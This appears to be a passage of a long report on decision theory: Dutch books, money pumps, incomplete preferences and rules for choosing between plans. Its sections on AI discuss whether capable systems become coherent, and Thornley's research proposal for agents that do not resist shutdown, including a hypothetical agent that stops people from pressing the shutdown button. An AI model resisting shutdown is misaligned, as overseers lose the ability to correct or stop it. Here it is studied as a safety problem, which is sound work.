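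A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two bets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1. The agent avoids both kinds of loss only if its two credences add up to 1.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) uses the same method to derive the rule for conditional probability. We can use its numbers in an example about a bus. The agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain, 0.7 that the bus will be late if it rains, and 0.2 that it will rain and the bus will be late. The last number should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The agent buys bets on the first two and sells a bet on the third, and the bookmaker refunds the second bet if it doesn't rain.

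| | Bet on rain | Bet on a late bus if it rains | Bet sold on both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | −$0.60 | 0 | +$0.20 | −$0.40 |
| Rain, bus on time | +$0.40 | −$0.70 | +$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Rain, bus late | +$0.40 | +$0.30 | −$0.80 | −$0.10 |

One objection to Dutch book arguments is that nobody has to buy and sell bets at the same price. Yudkowsky agrees that this would be unwise in real life, since better-informed people could choose which side of the bet to take. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for an argument that doesn't need a bookmaker. An agent that weights outcomes by 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain would swap one apple for a promise of 0.9 apples if it rains and 0.9 if it doesn't, because it values the promise at 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 apples. This argument shows that if an agent multiplies values by weights, the weights must add up to 1, but it doesn't show that the agent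 needs weights.

### Exploiting a violation of independence

Yudkowsky also adapts Allais's choices to show how an agent can lose by violating independence. Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1B | $5,000,000 | 90% |
| 2A | $1,000,000 | 50% |
| 2B | $5,000,000 | 45% |

The second pair is the same as the first, except for a 50% chance that the agent never gets to play. Under independence, this chance shouldn't affect which gamble is better.

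Suppose a switch is set to A. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the agent is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, the agent is choosing between 1A and 1B, so it pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved it one cent if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails.

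### Agents that look ahead

Neither of these schemes works on an agent that knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one. At the third trade, the coffee drinker would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to A at a total cost of $3, and the drinker would rather keep C at a cost of $1. The drinker knows they will refuse the second trade, so they accept the first and end up with C. They have paid $1 for a cup they prefer to the original, so nobody has exploited them. The agent with the switch can foresee that it would move the switch back, so it refuses to pay to move it in the first place.

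Gustafsson therefore uses a different pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz. The drinker again starts with A and knows about all three offers. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A and pay $1 | Go on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Get B for free | Go on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Get C for free | Keep A for free |

The drinker would accept the third offer because they prefer C to A. At the second offer, they would in effect be choosing between B and C, so they would take B. The first offer is then a choice between paying $1 for A and ending up with B, and the drinker pays if they prefer A to B by more than $1. But they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds more offers until the drinker pays over $1,000,000.

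We can exploit the violation of independence in the same way. This time the agent starts with 2B, in the form of a coin toss that gives it 1B on tails and nothing on heads.

1. Before the toss, the agent can pay one cent to keep this gamble and receive no further offers.
2. If it refuses and the coin lands tails, it can swap 1B for 1A.

The agent knows it would accept the swap, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing 2A. It prefers 2B to 2A by more than a cent, so it pays. This leaves it one cent worse off however the coin lands, because it could have had 2B for free by refusing both offers.

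Allais's original lotteries require a more elaborate scheme, because we can't tell from people's choices between them how they rank the parts. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two pairs someone with the usual preferences about the 100 tickets gets an option from. They get the option they like less in that pair, and would pay two cents to swap it for the other. Swapping whichever way the coin lands leaves their overall chances unchanged, at 16.5% for $2,500, 50% for $2,400 and 33.5% for nothing. They will therefore pay one cent before the toss to prevent themselves from paying two cents afterwards, even though they could have kept the same chances for free.

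Gustafsson accepts that the first payment is sensible, since the agent can't rely on its future self to refuse the later offers. He criticizes the agent's preferences, because they prevent it from reaching a free option that it prefers to the one it pays for.

### Agents that stick to a plan

The coffee drinker could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that plan even when C is available. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is its best-known defender. A resolute agent can avoid losing anything in these pumps.

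Gustafsson doubts that a rational agent with these preferences could do this. If the drinker still prefers C when refusing it, they act against a preference that is supposed to take everything they care about into account. If making the plan changes their preferences, they escape the money pump by giving up their cyclic preferences, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If the plan makes it impossible to accept C, the drinker has an option to bind themselves that wasn't part of the original problem.

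The drinker might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being exploited. The drinker could then prefer B to "A after paying for nothing", which would be a different outcome from "A". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because the drinker's reasons for making the plan no longer apply when the last offer arrives. He acknowledges that this view goes beyond a purely formal theory, since it restricts what a rational agent may care about.

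Gustafsson's replies also assume that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. This conflicts with Soares and Levinstein's functional decision theory, which evaluates whole policies, including what the agent would have done in situations that can no longer arise. Someone who finds that theory convincing has little reason to accept the assumption.

Resolute choice is a better defence of violating independence than of having cyclic preferences. The agent that prefers 2B to 2A has a clear favourite among its plans, which is to keep 2B and refuse both offers. It can stick to that plan, though this means turning down a certain million dollars if the coin lands tails. The coffee drinker has no favourite plan, because whichever cup a plan leads to, they prefer another. They can still avoid the pump by sticking to one plan, but they have to pick it arbitrarily.

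### If nobody is trying to exploit the agent

Hardly anyone meets a café owner like this one, and Richard Pettigrew objects that an agent may reasonably think it never will. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant. He isn't arguing that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and he thinks their rationality can't depend on which situations the agent happens to encounter. He takes the pump to reveal a fault that the preferences have even if nobody exploits it.

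This position is consistent, but it makes the loss less important than it first seemed. An agent that never meets an exploiter never makes these losing trades, so the money pump gives it little practical reason to change. We have to call its preferences faulty because of what would happen in a strange situation. This is easy to accept for the coffee drinker, who has a problem even without an exploiter. If all three cups are on the counter, whichever one they choose, they would have preferred another. Someone with Allais's preferences has no such problem in any single choice, so the argument for independence relies almost entirely on sequences of choices.

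An agent can miss out on a gain without being irrational. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. An agent that never stops accepting has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Even an agent with coherent preferences therefore has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer. Gustafsson concludes that the sign of irrationality is paying an exploiter for something the agent could have kept for free.

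By this standard, there is no money pump against agents that violate continuity. The robot that won't accept even a tiny risk of being stranded will pay a fixed fee to remove the remaining risk from a gamble that almost certainly gets it there on time. The fee stays the same whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. This looks extravagant, but the robot gets something for its money, and Gustafsson calls the argument "almost" a money-pump argument. He also gives a money-pump argument against incomplete preferences, although Elliott Thornley disputes that agents with such preferences must follow dominated strategies.

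### Wald's complete class theorem

Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments rather than proofs, and says the real argument is a theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states it roughly as follows. Suppose there is a set of possible worlds and a utility function on outcomes, and an agent makes observations before it acts. Then we can describe any agent whose strategy is not dominated by another as starting with some probabilities for the worlds, updating them by Bayes' rule on what it observes, and maximising expected utility.

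We can see how this works by giving the robot a battery light. The light is green 90% of the time if the charge would last and 20% of the time if it would run out. Otherwise it is red. The utilities are still 10, 8 and 0, and the robot has four strategies.

| Strategy | Average utility if the charge would last | Average utility if it would run out |
|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 10 | 0 |
| Always recharge | 8 | 8 |
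| Deliver on green, recharge on red | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Deliver on red, recharge on green | 8.2 | 1.6 |

The third strategy dominates the fourth, because it does better in both columns, so the fourth is never best. None of the first three dominates another, and which of them is best depends on the initial probability that the charge would last. "Always recharge" is best below about 0.47, following the light is best between about 0.47 and 0.97, and "always deliver" is best above about 0.97.

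Updating gives the same result. If the robot starts at 0.7, a green light raises the probability to about 0.91, so delivering scores 9.1 and beats recharging. A red light lowers it to about 0.23, so delivering scores only 2.3. A robot whose only goal was to avoid dominated strategies would therefore act as if it had probabilities and used Bayes' rule, even if it had no concept of either.

Of all these arguments, this one comes closest to deriving expected utility from the avoidance of dominated strategies, and it doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. But it assumes that the utilities are given in advance, and each number in the table is already an average weighted by known chances (9.8, for example, is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8). Someone with Allais's preferences rejects this kind of averaging, so the argument gives them no reason to change their preferences. The theorem also doesn't determine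 which initial probabilities are reasonable. In its simplest form, it covers finitely many worlds and lets the agent choose between strategies at random. With infinitely many worlds, it needs further conditions.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns where the utilities might come from. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing. If she had valued an orange at a fixed number of apples, she would not have accepted all three trades. The example supports consistent rates of exchange between goods, but it involves no uncertainty, so it can't replace the averaging that Wald's theorem assumes.

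### Will capable AI systems become coherent?

Some writers use these arguments to predict how artificial agents will behave. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an AI system that can modify itself will look for and remove ways it wastes time, matter, energy or space. His examples include circular preferences and Dutch books. He concludes that such systems will converge on maximising expected utility, whatever their initial design. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, adds that they will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions.

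Omohundro contrasts this process with evolution, which removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals actually encounter. He remembers a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Its ancestors had not encountered shiny bumpers. He argues that a self-improving system would consider situations that have not yet arisen and fix its weaknesses in advance.

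Yudkowsky's version doesn't require the system to modify itself, because its programmers may remove wasteful behaviour or training may select against it. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, strong and general optimisation should eliminate any incoherence simple enough for humans to predict. The claim is about how the agent looks to us, so it allows for incoherence too complicated for us to find. Yudkowsky also allows for exceptions, such as a system that becomes powerful by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware. He gives a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation.

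The philosopher Adam Bales replies in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025) that the benefits of complete immunity to money pumps probably don't outweigh the drawbacks. He accepts that developers, competition between systems and AI-assisted research will all push systems towards competence. But competition hasn't eliminated incoherence elsewhere. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles do little harm or voting has other advantages.

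Bales thinks the benefits of immunity to money pumps are small. To run a money pump, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. An adversary who can do all this can usually exploit the system in other ways that coherent preferences don't prevent, such as lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market.

Making a system's preferences coherent could have substantial downsides. Effort spent removing preference cycles can't go toward improving the system in other ways, such as making it better at financial reasoning. Maximising expected utility over very detailed descriptions of the world is also computationally intractable, so a system can at best approximate it.

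The most surprising drawback Bales describes arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives its successor the same preferences except that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C to A, so it will regard this payment as worse than useless, which gives it a reason not to remove the cycle from its successor's preferences.

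Bales concludes that the pressure towards coherence is real but limited. It should be strongest in situations that a system often encounters and in which others are likely to exploit the system. This view seems more plausible than Omohundro's prediction that self-improvement leads all the way to expected utility maximisation. It is also compatible with much of Yudkowsky's claim, since an incoherence that humans can easily predict is probably easy to find and remove. Rohin Shah raises the separate worry that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace answers that having preferences probably still creates some pressure to become more coherent.

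The prediction also does not follow from the argument about rationality. Gustafsson can dismiss resolute choice if it is irrational, but training rewards a system for avoiding losses, whether or not it does so rationally. A system with cyclic preferences could avoid losses by keeping to its plans, refusing to trade with strangers or stopping after the first bad deal. Selection could favour any of these habits, and none requires the system to make its preferences coherent.

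## Must a coherent agent be able to compare every pair of options?

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, like Wald's theorem, all assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning it can compare any two options. These arguments therefore don't apply to an agent that leaves some pairs unranked, and no single utility function can represent that agent's preferences.

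Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann thought that none of the axioms describes real people accurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose the hospital robot can take medicine to the ward or blood samples to the lab, and it prefers neither. It might find them equally good (a tie) or not rank them at all (a preference gap). We can't tell which from a single choice, because the robot has to do something and may pick at random in either case.

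We can tell a tie from a gap by improving one option slightly, which philosophers call sweetening. Any improvement breaks a tie, but some improvements leave a gap in place. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives an example of each in *There are no coherence theorems*. In the first, an agent chooses between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to either pot, the agent prefers that pot, so the original pots were tied. In the second, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and the agent's own long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg might well still leave the agent without a preference, in which case the agent has a gap.

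This is why a single utility function can't represent a gap. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. To represent these preferences, a utility function would have to give pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint and also give mint with chips a higher number than plain mint, which is impossible.

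In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley mentions that gaps can arise when goods are valuable in very different ways, when agents have limited access to their own preferences, or when their beliefs are imprecise. The robot's battery illustrates the last case. If the robot can only narrow the chance that the charge would last to between 0.7 and 0.9, delivering now scores anywhere from 7 to 9. Recharging scores 8, and even if it scored 8.1, the robot still couldn't tell which option was better.

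Thornley wants to give AI systems gaps in their preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown. Even if it finds a short run and a long run equally good, a small improvement to the long run will make it prefer that one and give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. No improvement to a run, however large, would close these gaps. Thornley's own gap between mint and pistachio ice cream is different, because he would prefer the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it. The training gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hides its earlier choices from it, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random. Thornley and his coauthors found that this works well in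 simple agents.

### Several utility functions at once

We can represent a gap by using a set of utility functions instead of one. In the expected multi-utility model, which Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published in 2004, the agent has a set U of utility functions, and

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every utility function in U.

If two utility functions in U rank a pair of options in opposite orders, the agent does not rank that pair. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes this as reserving judgement. If U has only one member, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

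Suppose the robot has two functions, the first giving more importance to the ward and the second to the lab.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A: medicine | 3 | 1 |
| B: samples | 1 | 3 |
| A−: medicine, slightly late | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A+: medicine, slightly early | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and A above A−, so the robot has those preferences too. They differ on how B ranks against each of the medicine options, so the robot has three gaps.

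Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries have this representation whenever they are transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. Their theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's without the completeness assumption. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets the resulting preferences as the comparisons the agent is confident about, which it may later extend to a fuller ranking.

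One cautious way to extend them is to find, for every function in the set, the sure amount of money that is as good as the gamble, and then value the gamble at the lowest of these amounts. For a 50% chance of $100, a function proportional to the amount of money gives $50 and a square-root function gives $25, so an agent with these two functions values the gamble at $25. This gives every gamble a single score, but the resulting preferences can violate independence.

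Another way is to add the functions. A and B then both score 4, A− scores 3 and A+ scores 5. This score never contradicts the robot's existing preferences, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) studies when such a score exists. But it also ranks B above A−, where the robot had a gap. This added ranking is arbitrary, because each function has its own scale. If we multiply the second function by ten, the robot's preferences stay the same, but B now scores 31 and A scores 13.

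A recent theorem by Duarte uses a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution over states and a quantum state for evaluating outcomes. The agent prefers one act to another only if the first is better according to every pair. Duarte also warns that a condition on the agent's overall preferences may not hold for every function in the set.

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) covers preferences that may violate completeness, transitivity or both. It builds on a representation that sorts the agent's probability or utility functions into overlapping groups. A is at least as good as B if every function in at least one group ranks A at least as high as B. For example, if any two of a board's three directors form a group, the board decides by majority vote, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

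*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incompleteness and intransitivity together in people's choices. It claims that nobody has yet expressed a model that allows both in the form shared by standard theories of risk, or tested such a model on data. The first claim looks too strong, because *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* describes an earlier result of this kind for gambles with known probabilities.

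### Gambles between options the agent can't rank

An agent can prefer a gamble to an option even if it has a gap between that option and each of the gamble's possible results. Suppose the robot could also restock a cupboard, which is worth 1.9 on both functions. It has a gap between restocking and each of tasks A and B. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 2 on both functions, so the robot prefers the toss to restocking.

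In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use this pattern to argue against gaps. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better than the other, and slightly improving the artist's life doesn't change this. A coin toss will decide two people's careers.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles swapped |
| Second lottery | Two artists, with slightly improved lives | Two bankers |

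The second lottery seems better for both people, because each has an even chance of the two careers in either lottery, but the artist's life is better in the second. Yet neither outcome of the second lottery seems better than either outcome of the first. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Negative Dominance implies that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the better lottery is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. If we accept both this principle and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall, we have to give up the claim that the two lives cannot be compared.

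They think that a defender of gaps should most naturally reject Negative Dominance, which fails in the multi-utility model. Suppose we value the artist's life at (3, 1), the improved version at (3.5, 1.5) and the banker's life at (1, 3), and add up the values for the two people. The first lottery is worth (4, 4) whichever way the coin lands. The second is worth (7, 3) on heads and (2, 6) on tails, for an average of (4.5, 4.5). The second lottery therefore has the higher average on both functions, although each of its results is better than (4, 4) on one function and worse on the other.

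A related disagreement concerns Caspar Hare's puzzle about sweetening an option without knowing what it is. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains the robot's medicine task and which contains the samples task. Someone then improves the task in the left envelope by 0.5 on both functions. The left envelope is now worth (2.5, 2.5) on average and the right one (2, 2), so the multi-utility model recommends the left. But if the robot could see inside, it would have a gap between the two tasks, whichever envelope held the medicine task.

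Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013) that decision theory needs revising because its orthodox form gives no advice to agents with gaps in their preferences. According to Tarsney and colleagues, Bales and colleagues accept a principle on which the left envelope isn't better. Francis and Gustafsson defend the opposite view in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, arguing that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. This view seems better, since the left envelope offers improved versions of the same two tasks with the same chances.

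### Trading across two gaps

Suppose the robot has the medicine task, A. A dispatcher offers to swap it for the samples, B, and then offers to swap B for the slightly late medicine task, A−. The robot has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so it may accept both swaps. It would then have gone from (3, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), which is worse on both functions. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

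Unlike the coffee drinker in Gustafsson's pump, the robot could refuse either swap without going against any of its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent with gaps should follow a policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, the robot would refuse A−, because A− is worse than A.

Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A, but Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. Everything the agent could reach by turning down A was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

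Gustafsson also has a version of the pump in which the agent's preferences do force it to lose. He argues that because nothing is wrong with choosing A− over B at the second step, the mistake must come earlier, so the agent is rationally required to keep A. He then uses this requirement to make the agent pay. But he assumes here, as in his replies to resolute choice, that only the options still available matter, whereas under Thornley's policy options that are no longer available can matter too. Thornley adds that an AI system could follow the policy even if Gustafsson is right that doing so is irrational.

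Bradley gives a case that makes the policy seem sensible for people too. On Monday, you put $50 in one of two boxes, one with tickets for a safari holiday and one with tickets for a scuba holiday. On Tuesday, you take one of the boxes. You can't rank the holidays, and $50 doesn't change that. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets, you have given up $50 for nothing. But if you faced only Tuesday's choice, either box would be fine. We therefore have to let past choices affect what is reasonable now, accept throwing away $50, or deny that anyone has gaps in their preferences. The first option seems the least bad.

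Some philosophers explain how an earlier choice could matter by saying that it commits the agent to one of the complete rankings compatible with its preferences. For example, if the robot swaps A for B, it adopts a ranking that puts B first, so it then has no reason to accept A−.

An agent could also avoid Chang's pump by trading only when it strictly prefers what it is offered. But this policy fails if the second offer is A+ instead of A−. The agent would refuse to swap A for B, so it could never swap B for A+, which is better than A on both functions. To avoid both mistakes, Thornley suggests the Caprice rule, named after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. An agent following this rule looks ahead and sees that it can get from A to A+, so it makes at least the first swap, after which it may keep B or go on to A+.

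### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's larger claim is that many writers on AI safety have relied on theorems that don't exist. By a "coherence theorem" he means a theorem stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He goes through the usual candidates:

- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies.
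- Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only the agent's credences and not its preferences.
- Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief behave like probabilities if they obey certain axioms, and it isn't about preferences either.
- Wald's complete class theorem does mention dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley also finds a mistake in Omohundro's 2007 derivation of expected utility. Omohundro ignored completeness, so he took the absence of cycles to mean that an agent ranks all its options. The robot's preferences between A, B and A− have no cycles, but they don't rank all three options.

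One commenter replied that Thornley's title is wrong. The commenter defined a coherence theorem more loosely, as any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, and said that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously qualifies. The commenter added that, by Thornley's reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because someone might reject their assumptions. The commenter also doubted that anyone believed the claim Thornley was attacking, since a very powerful AI system could violate the axioms in some trivial case that never comes up.

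Thornley answered that he was arguing against a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent with gaps and the right policy is a counterexample even to this. The dispute about the word "theorem" seems unimportant, but Thornley is right about the weaker claim, because none of the theorems on his list rules out such an agent.

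The commenter made a better objection by asking for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley tries to design such a system in his shutdown proposal.

### A rule for choosing between plans

Sami Petersen turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another. Then it eliminates any remaining option that ties with one it has already eliminated, and repeats this until nothing changes. For example, suppose the robot prefers X to Y and finds Y and Z equally good, but has a gap between X and Z. It eliminates Y because X is better, and then Z because Z is only as good as Y.

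The rule allows for this robot's preferences, which aren't transitive. According to *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are "Suzumura consistent". Preferences are Suzumura consistent when no circle of options, each ranked at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference.

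Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the rule to whole plans. An agent may follow any plan that is acceptable now, unless that plan was strictly worse than another it could have followed earlier. In Chang's pump, after swapping A for B, the robot has two acceptable plans, which are to keep B or to take A−. It may not take A−, because it could have kept A, which was better.

He proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The proofs cover several ways of making decisions over time.

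- An agent that reconsiders its plans at every step is safe if it knows what each choice will lead to. It is also safe under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice is safe even without this condition, so the result covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see inside the boxes.
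- A resolute agent is safe almost by definition, because it sticks to its original plan.

Strong Maximality without the condition about the past doesn't stop an agent that reasons backwards from following a dominated plan, because at each step the agent compares only the options available to it.

### Pressure to fill the gaps

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to remove them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, and he credits a colleague, Nate, with changing his mind.

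In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both like sausage best and cheese least, but disagree about some of the toppings in between.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

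Suppose there is a 25% chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 75% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, David expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5 and John expects 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. If they both give up their vetoes, John's expectation rises to 2.5, but David's drops to 2.25, so David wouldn't agree. Instead, John can give up his veto completely while David gives up his with a probability of one in three. They then get anchovy 75% of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 25%. Both are better off, because David now expects 2.75 and John 1.5.

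Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third option with either. The agent can fill these gaps in its preferences at random, with probabilities that keep the third option as likely as before. This shifts some probability from the worse option to the better one. If no such trio exists, a utility function can describe the agent. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable. They acknowledge some problems, such as what happens if John and David have different beliefs about which offers will come. John and David also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they agree to the contract.

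Thornley's answer focuses on this last problem. Vetoing every change that isn't a clear improvement is only one way to handle gaps. A pair following the Caprice rule would look ahead, and if they knew they could swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they would make the first swap without any contract. If they couldn't look ahead, they wouldn't know they had missed anything, so the loss would give them no reason to change their preferences. Someone designing or training an agent might notice the loss and fill the gaps for it, but that is different from claiming that agents will fill the gaps themselves.

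Wentworth replied that an agent can think about the future without knowing which offers it will get. Thornley extended his rule to cover this uncertainty. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be able to swap B for A+, and would always do so, then swapping A for B is worth (2.25, 2.25). The robot still has a gap between this and keeping A, which is worth (3, 1), so neither choice is a mistake.

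### Does planning close the gaps anyway?

Even if an agent with gaps in its preferences avoids losses, it might come to behave like an agent without gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. Suppose the robot chooses B over A and is then unexpectedly offered A− instead. It has to refuse, because A− is worse than the A it turned down. An observer would see it reliably choosing B over A−, as if it preferred B.

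Petersen proves a limit on how much freedom to choose agents can lose when they face choices they didn't foresee. If the new choices involve only outcomes that were already available, the agent remains as free as it was at the start. If they involve new outcomes, we can sort all the outcomes into classes so that the agent can rank any two in the same class but none in different classes. The number of outcomes among which the agent can still choose arbitrarily is at least the number of classes. The result assumes transitivity and doesn't cover chance events.

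For choices the agent does foresee, Petersen's argument is conceptual. A mule that can't rank hay and water may walk towards either. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay.

Wentworth objects that shutdown depends on what an agent does, not on which plans were acceptable to it beforehand. The agent might arbitrarily pick a plan that involves stopping people from pressing the shutdown button, then carry it out as if it had always preferred that plan. Petersen replies that an agent with several acceptable plans doesn't mind shifting probability between them. Thornley's proposal needs this property, and other parts of the proposal are supposed to stop the agent from interfering with the button.

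Planning can remove much of the robot's freedom to choose. Suppose, for example, that the robot will choose between A+ and B if a coin lands heads, and between A and B if it lands tails.

| Plan | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A+ on heads, A on tails | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| A+ on heads, B on tails | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| B on heads, A on tails | 2 | 2 |
| B either way | 1 | 3 |

The second plan is better than the third on both functions, so the robot can't plan to choose B over A+ on heads and A over B on tails, even though it has a gap in both choices. More generally, if the robot can also choose between plans at random, any plan that isn't dominated maximises some weighted average of the two functions, with the same weights for every choice. The robot can choose the weights, but it then acts like an agent with complete preferences.

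This supports Wentworth when an agent plans for most of its decisions in advance, but it matters less for agents that often face surprises. It also doesn't show that the agent should have had complete preferences from the start, because its two functions give no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

### Agents as coalitions

If we treat each utility function as a separate subagent's, the robot is a small coalition whose members can veto changes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks that agents in general consist of subagents that compete and cooperate. He doubts that a coalition should maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, with utility proportional to the amount they get. A coalition that maximises a weighted average will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent between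 every way of dividing it. They might prefer to toss a coin for it, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

Ngo suggests that coalitions should instead adopt procedures under which each member does best by acting honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. He imagines subagents using prediction markets to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle goals. He calls these ideas half-formed, and they don't yet provide a rule for choosing between the medicine and the samples.

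### Choosing without a single score

Petersen's rule is precise enough to check against the four tests from the start of the report. It passes the object test because it compares whole plans, and every utility function in the set assigns each plan one number. The robot also has to remember which plans it could have followed earlier.

The computation test is harder to pass. With two functions, the robot has to calculate two expected utilities for every plan instead of one. The extra computation is modest, but ten successive choices between two options already give 1,024 plans. An agent that maximises a single expected utility over whole plans has the same problem.

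The rule passes the violation test if we know the agent's utility functions. A robot that turns down A and later takes A− has broken the rule. Violations are harder to find if we know only the agent's choices. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, it becomes computationally hard to test whether a set of choices is compatible with maximising some preference.

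The rule falls short on the verdict test. It always leaves at least one plan if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, and it excludes every dominated plan. But the test requires a proposal to exclude all options but one unless there is a tie, and the rule leaves both A and B, which aren't tied. The more the utility functions disagree, the fewer plans the rule excludes.

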